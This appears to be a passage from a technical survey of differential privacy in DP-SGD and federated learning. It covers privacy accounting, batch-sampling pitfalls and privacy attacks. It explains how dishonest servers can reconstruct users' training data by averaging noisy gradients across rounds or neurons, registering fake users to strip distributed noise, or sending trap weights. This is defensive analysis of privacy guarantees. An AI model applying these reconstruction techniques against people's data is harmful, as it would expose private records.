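Higher orders give more weight to rare, large losses, so the total is larger, but the conversion adds less to it. The best whole-number order here is 4. The total at order 2 is 1.72, the same as μ² in the limit formula, because both measure the variance of the likelihood ratio.

The original moments accountant used a looser conversion, R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), which gives 7.5 in this example. The newer conversion, from Balle and colleagues, lowers the bound to 6.7 without changing the training. The exact ε is at most 6.7, and the 6.0 from the limit formula may be too low.

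### Privacy-loss distributions

The Rényi bound is loose because a single order only partially describes the privacy loss. An accountant that tracks the full distribution of the loss avoids this looseness. Losses from separate rounds add, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the one-round distributions. When batches are drawn at random and the noise is Gaussian, this convolution has no simple formula, but a computer can approximate it.

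Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) computed the total quickly enough for very long runs in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*. Their program cuts off the extreme tails of the one-round loss and rounds the rest to evenly spaced values. It then convolves the result with itself T times using the fast Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. Finally, it computes δ as the average of 1 − e^(ε − Y) over the outcomes in which Y exceeds ε, where Y is the total loss with the record present.

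Rounding introduces an error in every training round, and these errors could add up over thousands of rounds. The program therefore shifts each rounded distribution so that its mean matches the original. The errors then have mean zero and largely cancel, so their total over T rounds grows like √T instead of T, just as the noise does when an attacker adds up measurements. A grid spacing of about 0.0003 is enough to get ε within 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, with an error of at most 10⁻⁸ in δ. With that spacing, the total error could reach 3 if the errors all had the same sign.

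The program outputs two curves, an upper and a lower bound on the true δ at each ε. Under the settings just given, the true δ at any ε is at most the computed δ at ε − 0.1, plus 10⁻⁸, and at least the computed δ at ε + 0.1, minus 10⁻⁸. Gopi and colleagues checked the program on runs with q = 1, where the exact Gaussian answer is available, and the exact curve fell between the two bounds.

They then compared the methods at q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The Rényi accountant significantly overestimated ε, while the limit formula significantly underestimated it. Bu and colleagues had earlier reported ε = 5.07 from the limit formula where the moments accountant gave 7.10, and attributed the difference to a sharper analysis. That probably explains some of the difference, but some may have come from the formula's error. The formula is useful for seeing how μ depends on q, T and σ, but a published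 guarantee should come from an upper bound on ε.

### When a Rényi accountant beats the lossless ones

Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found a common setting in which accountants that keep the whole privacy loss distribution do worse than a Rényi accountant. This is unexpected because these accountants, called "lossless", can convert to any (ε, δ) pair without loosening the bound, so they should always do at least as well.

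Unlike in the Poisson sampling setting, each batch contains a fixed number of records drawn at random from the dataset, and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ for σ = 2 when each batch contains 1 per cent of the data.

| Rounds T | Bok's Rényi accountant | Lossless accountant |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.77 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.44 | 2.51 |
| 4,000 | 4.75 | 5.28 |
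| 16,000 | 10.48 | 11.83 |
| 32,000 | 15.83 | 18.16 |

The Rényi accountant gives a much higher ε than the other accountant at first, but the two values become equal before 1,000 rounds, and by 32,000 the Rényi value is 13 per cent lower. At σ = 1, however, the Rényi value was higher at every run length for which the accountants gave an ε below 20, and at σ = 8 the two were nearly equal.

Both kinds of accountant replace the real datasets with a pair of worst-case distributions for one round, but the pair must meet different requirements for each. A lossless accountant tracks δ at every ε, including negative values, so its pair must give a δ at least as large as every real pair of neighbours does at every ε. For positive ε, the worst case compares a record with a large gradient to one that contributes nothing, and for negative ε it is the same two records in reverse order. No single pair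 of records is worst in both ranges, so the accountant combines the two cases into an artificial pair that is worse than anything a real dataset can produce.

A Rényi accountant working at one order only needs a pair that maximises the Rényi divergence at that order. Bok showed that two mixtures of two-dimensional Gaussians achieve this maximum, so no stitching is necessary. Converting the result to ε still loses some tightness, but only once, at the end of the run. The lossless accountant overstates the privacy loss in every round, which is why it becomes the worse of the two as T grows. For a very large number of rounds with a low sampling rate and σ = 4, Bok's formulas imply that the lossless accountant's μ is about 14 per cent larger than the Rényi accountant's.

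The overestimate of ε comes from the choice of loss distribution, since the conversion from that distribution to ε is still exact. With Poisson sampling under add-or-remove, an accountant can track the two directions separately through the whole run and report the larger ε, so it needs no artificial pair. Bok leaves open whether a better lossless method could avoid the problem for fixed-size batches too.

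### Batches in the analysis and batches in the code

Poisson batches vary in size, which GPUs handle inefficiently, and drawing them requires random access to a large dataset. Many programs instead shuffle the records once per epoch and split them into equal batches, but still report the ε computed for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) showed that this ε can substantially understate the privacy loss.

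One reason is that shuffling uses each record exactly once per epoch, whereas Poisson sampling with 100 batches per epoch leaves a given record out of an epoch 37 per cent of the time.

Fixed batch sizes cause a further problem. Suppose every other record has a clipped gradient of length C pointing directly away from the target's. The target's batch then has one fewer of these gradients, so its sum stands out by 2C if the target is present. If a blank has replaced the target, the sum still stands out by C. The empty place helps the attacker to find the right batch in both cases. Repeating the variance calculation for this example gives

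μ ≈ q√(T(e^(4/σ²) − 2e^(2/σ²) + e^(1/σ²))).

For 100 epochs of 100 batches at σ = 2, the total is 0.84, compared with 0.53 for Poisson sampling. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these correspond to ε of about 3.6 and 2.1. The two formulas agree when there is much more noise, and the gap between them widens when there is less.

Van Dijk and Nguyen point out that if the batch size is fixed, including the target pushes out another record, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C, even when every round draws a fresh random batch. Poisson sampling avoids this doubling as long as the attacker doesn't learn how many records were in the batch.

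Two newer schemes are meant to keep the convenience of shuffling while giving stronger privacy. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, by Chua and colleagues (2025), the trainer puts each record into one of the epoch's batches at random, independently of the other records. Every record still takes part once per epoch, but batch sizes vary, and removing the target record leaves no empty place in a batch. *Privacy Amplification by Random Allocation*, by Shenfeld and Feldman (2025), covers the more general case where each record takes part in k rounds chosen at random from T.

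The variance calculation suggests why these schemes should do about as well as Poisson sampling. With B batches per epoch, the likelihood ratio for one epoch is the average of B terms e^((z − 1/2)/σ²), one for each batch. Its variance is (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/B, which is also the total variance for B Poisson rounds with q = 1/B. The limit formula therefore applies unchanged over many epochs at moderate noise.

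### The division that the standard analysis leaves out

After adding noise, DP-SGD divides the sum by a batch size, which is harmless if that number is fixed in advance. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, examined programs that compute it from the data. The standard analysis covers the noisy sum, but these programs release that sum divided by Nq, where N is the number of records, by Nq rounded down, or by the actual batch size. Each of these divisors can differ between neighbouring datasets, which makes the noise differ in size too. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, had already noticed the problem for division by Nq but did not work out its effect.

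Adding one record to N changes Nq by a factor of (N + 1)/N, so the noise shrinks by about one part in N. A single coordinate would never reveal this, but a model has many. In the worst case all the gradients lie along one line, and every other coordinate contains pure noise. With n coordinates, an attacker can measure the size of the noise to within about one part in √(2n). The signal-to-noise ratio of this test is therefore roughly

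√(2n)/N

per round, and it grows with √T like any other. Neither σ nor q appears in it. More noise doesn't help, since the attacker is measuring the noise itself.

For a model with 1.5 million parameters and 60,000 training records, the ratio is 0.03 per round and 2.9 after 10,000 rounds. Rounding the batch size down makes some cases far worse. Wang and colleagues considered 140,199 records with q = 0.005, where one more record raises the rounded batch size from 700 to 701 and changes the noise by one part in 700. For the same model, the ratio is then about 2.5 in one round and 35 over 200 rounds, while the limit formula gives 0.007 at their σ = 10. At this q, adding a record changes the rounded batch size for only about one dataset size in 200. For the others, the division is the same with and without the record, so the standard guarantee holds.

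Wang and colleagues do not give a single corrected ε, because the change depends on the number of parameters, the number of records and the kind of division. In some of their one-round examples, an attacker who misses half of the records that were present has a false-alarm rate below 20 per cent, while the standard analysis puts that rate above 40 per cent. They also tested single training rounds from four published methods with σ = 10, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. These tests used datasets of four and five records, which make the effect as large as possible. They also cite an earlier audit of Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, in which Cebere and colleagues measured an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets where the library reported about 1.2. In that audit, the reported figure was accurate on large datasets, though the models had few parameters.

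Dividing by the expected batch size, Nq, reveals the number of records, N. This breaks the add-or-remove guarantee, because an attacker who knows every record but one can tell from N whether the last one is there. The leak matters less if the trainer publishes the size of the dataset anyway. Under replace-one or zero-out, N stays the same, so dividing by Nq is harmless. Dividing by the actual batch size can still leak information under Poisson sampling if the target may be a blank that does not count towards the batch, because the batch size then depends on whether the target was drawn.

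Choosing the divisor before looking at the data and keeping it fixed solves this problem. Since version 1.0, Opacus has divided by Nq, rounded down, by default, but it also has a setting that leaves the noisy sum undivided, and the standard analysis is correct for that setting.

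## How many rounds must be averaged before the noise stops protecting?

A trainer uses the formula to calculate μ from the number of rounds. An attacker can choose how strong the evidence should be and solve the same formula for the number of rounds to collect.

The attacker's task is simplest when the target's clipped gradient is the same vector of length C in every round and the attacker knows that the target takes part in all of them. Averaging T rounds then gives the familiar signal-to-noise ratio of √T/σ. For this ratio to reach a chosen value μ*, the attacker needs

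T = σ²μ*²

rounds.

| σ | ε of one round at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Rounds to reach μ* = 1 | Rounds to reach μ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 100 | 900 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

An attacker who starts with even odds and reaches μ* = 3 guesses correctly 93 per cent of the time. After a single round with σ = 100, the attacker is right only 50.2 per cent of the time, but enough rounds overcome even this much noise. Doubling σ only quadruples the number of rounds the attacker needs.

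People more often state ε than σ. An older rule for Gaussian noise, which *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (2024) quotes, sets σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε for ε below 1. Putting this into the formula gives

T = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · μ*²/ε²,

or about 23.5 μ*²/ε² at δ = 10⁻⁵. Halving the ε of each round therefore quadruples the number of rounds needed. The rule adds more noise than a given ε requires, so a trainer who uses the exact conversion has less protection against averaging. At ε = 0.34, the rule gives σ ≈ 14 and the attacker needs about 200 rounds to reach μ* = 1, compared with 100 under the exact conversion. With the exact conversion, halving ε to 0.17 raises that number to about 360, slightly short of fourfold.

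An attacker who doesn't know which rounds used the target needs far more rounds. When σ is large, secret random sampling reduces the ratio to q√T/σ, so the number of rounds needed is T = σ²μ*²/q². With σ = 10 and q = 0.01, reaching μ* = 1 takes about a million rounds, and the target participates in about 10,000 of them. If the attacker knew which ones, 100 participations would be enough, and the target would reach that number in about 10,000 rounds.

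### A budget for each round or for the whole run

Suppose a trainer promises ε = 0.34 for each round and sets no limit on the number of rounds. Every round can meet that promise, but an attacker can still reach μ = 3 after 900 rounds and μ = 10 after 10,000. A larger σ increases the number of rounds needed to reach these values but doesn't prevent an attacker from reaching them.

A trainer who instead fixes the total μ in advance for T rounds has to choose

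σ = √T/μ.

For μ = 1 over 1,000 rounds, σ has to be about 31.6. Each round then has μ = 0.032 and ε of about 0.1. An attacker who averages all 1,000 rounds reduces the noise from 31.6C to 31.6C/√1,000 = C, so the ratio of C to the noise is 1, the μ that the trainer promised. No other way of combining the rounds can give a higher ratio, because the composed guarantee covers anything computed from the transcript.

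| Rounds seen | μ at σ = 10 | μ at σ = 31.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.03 × √10 ≈ 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 6.3 | 2 |

In the last row, the trainer plans for 1,000 rounds but continues to 4,000 with the same noise. The total μ doubles to 2, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ rises from 4.4 to 10. Keeping μ at 1 would have required σ = 63 from the start.

Federated learning papers use the same rule in their algorithms. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) has each client run K noisy training steps in each of R communication rounds, and scales the noise in proportion to √(RK)/μ. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses Rényi privacy, where the privacy loss over T rounds is αT/(2σ²) at order α, and keeps this total within an overall budget, so four times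 as many rounds require twice the noise.

Even with a different measure of leakage, limiting each round is not enough unless the number of rounds is also limited. In *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) let each round transmit at most κ of information about a client's data. The total over n rounds can reach nκ, so their protection depends on capping n as well.

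Trainers can use averaging too. In *Concentrated Differentially Private Gradient Descent with Adaptive per-Iteration Privacy Budget* (2018), when a noisy gradient is too inaccurate to use, the trainer measures the same gradient again and takes an average of the two results that gives more weight to the more accurate one. This average is exactly as accurate as a single measurement made with the two measurements' combined privacy budget.

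### When the gradient changes

Real gradients rarely stay fixed, because the model changes after every round. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes how this complicates an attack on computers that train a model together without a central server. The attack extends a simpler attack on gossip averaging, in which each computer starts with a private number and repeatedly averages values with its neighbours. The starting numbers stay fixed, so each message gives the attacker another equation in the same unknowns. In gradient descent, each step adds new unknowns, so the attacker has to assume that some of the gradients are similar.

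A simple model shows how much drift can limit a plain average. Suppose the target's clipped gradients all have length C, the cosine of the angle between neighbouring rounds is λ, and the cosine between rounds k steps apart is λ^k. Over a long run, the changing directions partly cancel, and the average gradient shrinks like 1/√T, just as the noise does. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore levels off at about

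√((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)) / σ.

With λ = 0.99, this is about 14/σ, the same as 199 rounds of a fixed gradient would give. At σ = 100, the ratio never exceeds 0.14, however many rounds the attacker averages.

An attacker who wants to test for a known record can avoid this limit, as before, by measuring each round's noisy gradient along the direction of the record's own gradient in that round. If the clipped gradient has length c_t in round t, and the attacker weights each measurement by that length before adding them up, the signal-to-noise ratio of the total is

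√(c₁² + … + c_T²) / (σC).

When every length is C, this is √T/σ again, however much the gradient turns.

A record's gradient usually gets shorter as the model learns the record. Clipping cuts every gradient longer than C to length C, so each round adds less evidence only once the gradient is shorter than C. If the length starts at C and halves every 100 rounds, the squared lengths add up to only about 73C² over an unlimited run. At σ = 10, this limits the attacker to μ = 0.85, while the formal guarantee after 10,000 rounds is μ = 10. The guarantee is larger because it must also cover records the model never learns, such as a mislabelled image, whose gradients may stay long throughout.

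Two attacks on real models worked less well when gradients were small. In *AGIC*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022) reconstruct images from updates that the server collects in different epochs. They observe that gradients shrink and reconstructions get worse as training goes on, so their attack gives updates from later epochs a tenth of the weight of those from the first. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) recovered film reviews from noisy gradients. Their attack was less successful when the model already classified a review correctly, because the gradient was then close to zero and the noise obscured it.

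### A server that sends the same weights again

In federated learning, the server controls the weights it sends out and chooses which users take part, as Boenisch and colleagues point out. A dishonest server could therefore send one user the same weights every round. If the user computes each update on the same data, the clipped gradient stays the same and only the noise changes, so the server can take a plain average of the updates without knowing anything about the user's data in advance. If the user draws a fresh batch each round, the average instead approaches the user's typical update.

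The number of rounds depends on how much of the noise the server can avoid. In the distributed scheme that Boenisch and colleagues attack, M users share the job of adding noise, so each adds only σC/√(M − 1). The server can fill the other M − 1 places with fake users who add none. With σ = 10 and 101 users, the target's own noise is just C, so reaching μ* = 3 takes nine rounds instead of 900.

Their own attack needs only one malicious round per target, which makes the server harder to catch. It averages noisy copies of a record from different neurons within one gradient. They also mention an earlier attack that manipulates the weights over several rounds to collect more updates from the same user. A phone could limit such attacks by counting the rounds it joins and refusing to continue after a set number. If the user doesn't trust the server, the phone's own noise has to be large enough to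 protect the user's data over that many rounds.

### Experiments with several rounds

Testing for a known record is easier than recovering an unknown one, because the attacker can compute the expected gradients directly. To recover an unknown record, attackers use gradient inversion. They start with a random image, compute its gradient, and adjust the image until its gradient matches the observed one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have extended these attacks to harder settings, including leakage over multiple rounds.

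With several rounds, the attacker can look for one image that matches every observed gradient, using each round's weights to compute the match for that round. If the noise is Gaussian and equally large in each round, the most likely image is the one with the smallest total squared mismatch. This attack can therefore also work when the gradients change direction between rounds, as long as the attacker can find that image, which is a hard search problem.

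*Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much extra rounds help an attacker. The attacker is a server that follows the training procedure but keeps the gradients a client computes on the same batch at different times. It reconstructs the images separately from each gradient, then combines the reconstructions, for example by taking the median of each pixel, so that a few failures don't spoil the result. The table gives the quality of the recovered images in decibels, where a gain of 10 means the mean squared pixel error is ten times smaller.

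| Images in the batch | One gradient | One gradient, several searches combined | Several gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 24.9 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 22.2 |
| 16 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 19.4 |

For eight images, using several gradients instead of one reduced the squared error to about an eighth. Combining several searches on a single gradient hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from the extra rounds. Extra gradients also helped with text. With a three-layer network and batches of eight news reports, the attack recovered 31 per cent of the words from one gradient, 41 from five and 61 from ten.

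These gains come from having more equations, not from averaging away privacy noise. Each gradient supplies at most one equation per model parameter, and a batch of images can contain more unknown pixel values than the model has parameters. Li and colleagues give the example of a network with about 50,000 parameters and a batch of 128 small colour images, which contain about 393,000 pixel values. Even without noise, the attacker would need at least eight gradients to have as many equations as unknowns.

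They also tested the attack with Gaussian noise on batches of eight larger photographs, and it still recovered better images than attacks that used one gradient. They added little noise and gave no ε, so the result can't be compared with T = σ²μ*². It supports the general claim that extra rounds help an attacker overcome noise, but it doesn't measure how many rounds a properly set privacy budget can withstand.

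An attacker also has to know which gradients came from the same batch. Li and colleagues inferred the labels of the images in each batch, then grouped gradients with matching labels and similar directions. For 10,000 photographs from 100 classes, this grouped at least 99.9 per cent of the gradients correctly. The attack also worked when the server didn't see the client in every round. In a simulation with 20 clients, image quality fell only from 24.4 to 21.8 decibels when the server picked a tenth of the clients per round, because the attacker could wait until ten gradients of the same batch had arrived.

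Averaging works only if the same batch comes back. With Poisson sampling, or if the client reshuffles its data every epoch, a record is usually batched with different records each time. To handle this, Xu and colleagues made a rough reconstruction from each update, paired the most similar images from two epochs, and then reconstructed each image from both updates together. They paired 98 per cent of images correctly when each batch held one image, but only about 70 per cent when it held four.

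In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding a second epoch helped less than adding rounds did. For 200 images in batches of one, the attack's reconstruction quality was 20.4 decibels using the first epoch alone, 19.1 using the second alone, and 21.5 using both. Averaging two equally good copies with independent errors would gain 3 decibels, but this attack gained only 1.1 over the better epoch. The experiment had no privacy noise, and much of the error came from the search itself, which can fail in the same way twice.

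Gradients can help an attacker even when they come from rounds that are far apart. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning*, attacked recommendation systems that keep each user's preference data on the device. One gradient left too many possible reconstructions, but gradients from additional steps ruled some of them out, even when the steps were up to 230 apart. The attack worked best early in training and got worse as the model converged, as shrinking gradients would suggest.

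### Repeated reports and daily budgets

Designers of systems that collect statistics from people's devices faced the same problem before it became a concern in federated learning. Suppose your phone answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. One report has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and leaves considerable doubt about the true answer. But if the phone makes a new random choice every day, the majority of 31 reports is wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

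A daily limit does not stop privacy loss from accumulating across days. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) found that Apple's system gave each piece of data an ε of 1 or 2 but allowed a total of up to 16 per day across four uses, such as learning which emojis people type. The system renewed this budget every day. Under basic composition, the permitted loss was therefore 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in, or 480 after 30 days. This is the worst case, which an attacker can approach only if they can link one user's reports across days and the reports concern the same facts. But the total had no limit, as in DP-SGD when the trainer fixes σ and keeps adding rounds.

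Google's RAPPOR system, which collected statistics from web browsers, avoided the problem by reusing answers. *RAPPOR* (2014) warns that ordinary randomised answers, repeated over time, would almost certainly reveal the truth. The browser therefore uses memoisation: it randomises its answer once, stores the result, and uses it in place of the truth from then on. If the stored answer has ε = ln 3, the guarantee stays at ln 3 even after infinitely many reports.

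The browser also adds fresh randomness to each report, so that nobody can track a user by an unchanging answer. Someone who collects enough reports can average out this second layer of noise, but they learn only the stored answer, which is itself random. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) explains that the browser keeps a separate stored answer for each value. Two stored answers are enough if the truth alternates between two values, but if it keeps taking new values, the browser has to randomise afresh each time, and the protection can weaken when those values all reflect the same underlying fact.

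The same record gives a slightly different gradient whenever the weights change. A phone could store its noisy gradient and return it again if the server sent identical weights, but the server could get around this by changing the weights very slightly. The phone couldn't safely reuse just the noise either, because the server could subtract one noisy gradient from another, which would cancel the noise and reveal exactly how the gradient had changed.

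## Does averaging over many neurons cancel the noise too?

An attacker can sometimes get many noisy measurements from a single round. In some networks, one gradient contains dozens of copies of the same training record, each with separate noise, and averaging them reduces the noise. However, the copies must share one clipping norm, so each copy gets weaker as their number grows. At best, the average has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a single copy that uses the whole norm.

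### Copies of a record in one gradient

In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives the whole input. It multiplies the input x by its weights w and adds a number b, called the bias. In the common design that these attacks exploit, the neuron outputs w·x + b if this is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron that outputs zero is called inactive.

Suppose that raising w·x + b slightly changes the loss at a rate c. Raising one weight changes w·x + b in proportion to the input value it multiplies, and raising the bias changes it one for one. The gradient is therefore

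c·x for the weights and c for the bias.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x, the training record itself. For example, if a record is (2, 1, 3) and one neuron has c = 0.5, its weight gradient is (1, 0.5, 1.5) and its bias gradient is 0.5. Another neuron with c = −0.2 has a weight gradient of (−0.4, −0.2, −0.6) and a bias gradient of −0.2. Both divisions give (2, 1, 3). An inactive neuron has c = 0, so both of its gradients are zero and x can't be recovered from them.

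With a batch of records, each neuron's gradient is a sum over the records that activate it. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then gives a mixture of those records, with coefficients that add up to one but can be negative. The division gives a clean copy of a record only if no other record in the batch activates that neuron.

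One record often has several such neurons. Without noise, they yield identical copies of the record, so the extra copies add no detail. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) merges the copies and uses the neurons that produced them to check that a candidate is a real record and not a mixture. With noise, each copy has different errors, which an attacker can try to average away.

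### The attack with fake users

Boenisch and colleagues used this redundancy in their 2023 attack on federated learning with distributed noise. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, showed the server only the sum of the users' updates.

The server fills every place but the target's with fake users, who send zeros and add no noise, so the sum equals the target's update with only the target's share of the noise. The cryptography works as designed, but it relies on the other participants being real. As evidence that the attack is realistic, Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers had already put 189 fake devices into the training of Google's keyboard for a research project.

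The server also sends the target a model whose manipulated weights make each neuron respond to only a few records. The same researchers introduced these "trap weights" in 2021. In batches of 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the weights made some images individually extractable from as many as 70 of the layer's 1,000 neurons.

The server does not know in advance which neurons hold the same image, so it divides each weight gradient by its bias gradient, discards the noisiest results, groups similar ones and averages each group. Boenisch and colleagues tested this with C = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100 users in the round. For batches of 10 and 20 images, the averaged images were clearer than the separate copies, and they improved as the group had more copies.

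They also tested rounds in which the server controlled only some of the other users. These rounds had 50 participants with 20 images each.

| Honest users, including the target | Share of the target's images individually extractable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 0.133 |
| 40 | 0.000 |

Honest users add their own gradients as well as noise. Boenisch and colleagues attribute the decline to these gradients, which overlap with the target's in the sum. The measured signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions only halved, from 0.015 to 0.007. A privacy guarantee can't rely on this overlap, because a strong adversary can subtract the other users' gradients.

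Trap weights are no longer the state of the art for extracting records from noiseless gradients. With 1,000 neurons, they recover about half of a batch of 100. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover 94 to 100 per cent of batches of up to 128 ImageNet photographs without manipulating the weights. Their method extracts a record that is the only one to activate some neuron, subtracts that record's gradient from the total, and looks for other records that the subtraction has isolated. A wrong subtraction corrupts every later step, so noise would probably harm this method more than it harms simple averaging.

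### How little noise the target had

In the test with σ = 0.1 and M = 100 users, each user's share of the noise, σC/√(M − 1), was about 0.01C. If nobody else adds noise, the target's μ for that layer is about 100, which corresponds to an ε of about 5,400 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A guarantee that weak does not rule out an attacker reconstructing images from the gradient.

The guarantee would have been weak even if every user had been honest, because the total noise would have been about 0.1C, giving μ = 10 and ε = 92 for a single round. The fake users made the noise protecting the target ten times smaller still.

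The weakness of distributed noise doesn't depend on these settings. If h of the M users are honest, the noise in the sum is

σC·√(h/(M − 1)),

so a user who trusts nobody has to count on h = 1. With 100 users, giving the target μ = 1 on their own noise would take σ of about 10, so the sum would have noise of 10C even in an honest round, as it does in local privacy.

An older attack on secure aggregation, by Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, affects the noise differently. The server sends different models to different users so that everyone except the target computes a gradient of zero. But the other users are real and still add noise to their zero gradients, so the distributed privacy guarantee can survive.

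Boenisch and colleagues considered several defences against fake users. Users could decide when to take part, or check that the other participants are real, but a server that registers the devices can register fake ones too. A cryptographic protocol could add the full noise before the server sees the sum. They knew of no such protocol for gradients and expected that any would take too many computing resources for large models. For the time being, they advised users either to join only if they trust the server or to add enough noise themselves.

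### The limit from shared clipping

Suppose that a record activates k neurons equally and that its clipped gradient has length C. The k weight gradients, joined end to end, form one vector of length C. (The bias gradients take up a small part of the length, which this calculation ignores.) If each copy has length s, then √(k·s²) = C, so

s = C/√k.

Every copy has noise of σC in each coordinate. Averaging the k copies leaves the signal at C/√k and reduces the noise to σC/√k. The signal-to-noise ratio is

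(C/√k) / (σC/√k) = 1/σ,

whatever k is. A record that activates 70 neurons gives 70 copies, each with about an eighth of the signal-to-noise ratio that one neuron could have had alone. Averaging restores the full ratio but cannot exceed it.

If the copies differ in length, the attacker gets the highest ratio, √(s₁² + … + s_k²)/(σC), by lining up their signs and weighting each one by its length. The sum under the square root can't exceed C², because all the neurons share one round's clipping norm. The formula for averaging over rounds has the same form, but each round can contribute as much as C² to the sum. With σ = 10, averaging 100 neurons in one round gives a ratio of at most 0.1, while averaging 100 rounds can reach 1.

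The server cannot get around this limit by choosing particular weights. It fixes the weights before the user computes the gradient, and the one-round guarantee of μ = 1/σ holds for every model and covers any clusters and averages the server computes afterwards. But the limit applies separately to each part of the model that has its own clipping norm. Boenisch and colleagues clipped each layer to C, so the gradients of a six-layer network could together reach a ratio of √6/σ, or about 2.4/σ.

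Averaging can still make a large visible difference, because recognising a picture is harder than detecting that it is present. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, studied an attacker who replaces the model with a single weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient is then the record itself, clipped and with noise added. They chose this design to keep the number of parameters as low as possible, since extra ones would lengthen the gradient and add to the total noise.

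For a record of N values, they show that the expected correlation between the original and the reconstruction is at most

1/√(1 + Nσ²).

With N = 1,000, this is 95 per cent at σ = 0.01 and 3 per cent at σ = 1. The mean squared error per value is at least σ²C². These results are for an attacker who knows nothing about what the data look like. An attacker with a good model of natural images could do better.

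A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The table applies the formula to an image whose gradient has length C and is spread evenly over 70 neurons.

| Noise in each coordinate | μ | Correlation from one copy, at most | Correlation from the average of 70, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01C (only the target adds noise) | 100 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 0.1C (all 100 users add noise) | 10 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| C | 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

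The first row is close to the setting of Boenisch and colleagues. A single copy barely resembles the image, but the average looks much like it. If 20 images shared the clipped gradient equally, the figure for the average would drop from 0.87 to about 0.37. In the last row, averaging 70 copies still helps by a factor of about eight, but the result is almost pure noise.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, give a bound that at first seems to contradict the limit. They analysed networks with one hidden layer of m neurons and random weights. If the noise has standard deviation τ and the unclipped gradient has length G, their lower bound on the reconstruction error is of the order of

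τ · max(1, G/C) · √(d/m),

where d is the number of input values. The factor √(d/m) suggests that a wider layer gives the attacker a better picture.

But a wider layer also has a longer gradient. Liu and colleagues show that the noise variance needed for differential privacy grows in proportion to m, which implies that the gradient's length grows like √m. Once the gradient is being clipped, G/C also grows like √m and cancels the √m in the denominator. With τ = σC, the bound becomes a constant times σ√d, which doesn't depend on the width. A wide layer therefore helps the attacker only if the noise stays fixed and the longer gradient isn't clipped.

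### When more copies do help

A record's gradient is often shorter than C, in which case clipping leaves it unchanged and an extra active neuron adds a new copy without weakening the others. The table shows what happens if each neuron contributes a weight gradient of length 0.1C before clipping.

| Active neurons | Total length before clipping | Length of each copy after clipping | Ratio after averaging |
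|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1C | 0.1C | 0.1/σ |
| 25 | 0.5C | 0.1C | 0.5/σ |
| 100 | C | 0.1C | 1/σ |
| 400 | 2C | 0.05C | 1/σ |

Up to 100 neurons, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of copies, as it does when averaging over rounds, and then it stops growing. Extra neurons only let the attacker use more of the privacy loss that the formal guarantee already allows.

A malicious server can also make the gradient larger by sending a model that makes large errors. *MAUI* (2025), an attack on federated transfer learning, trains part of the model on wrong labels so that it misclassifies most of the user's records. The gradients of these records are then large and similar in length, which makes it easier to reconstruct the records from clipped and noised updates.

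Boenisch and colleagues found that neurons with large gradients gave clearer copies than neurons with small ones. Clipping limits the length of the whole layer's gradient but not the share of any one neuron, and every neuron gets the same amount of noise. They built a model that directed most of the loss to 100 of the 1,000 neurons. With C = 1 and noise of 0.001, the best copies were clearer than when all 1,000 neurons contributed. The clipping limit predicts this, since each copy can have length C/√100 = 0.1C instead of C/√1,000 = 0.03C.

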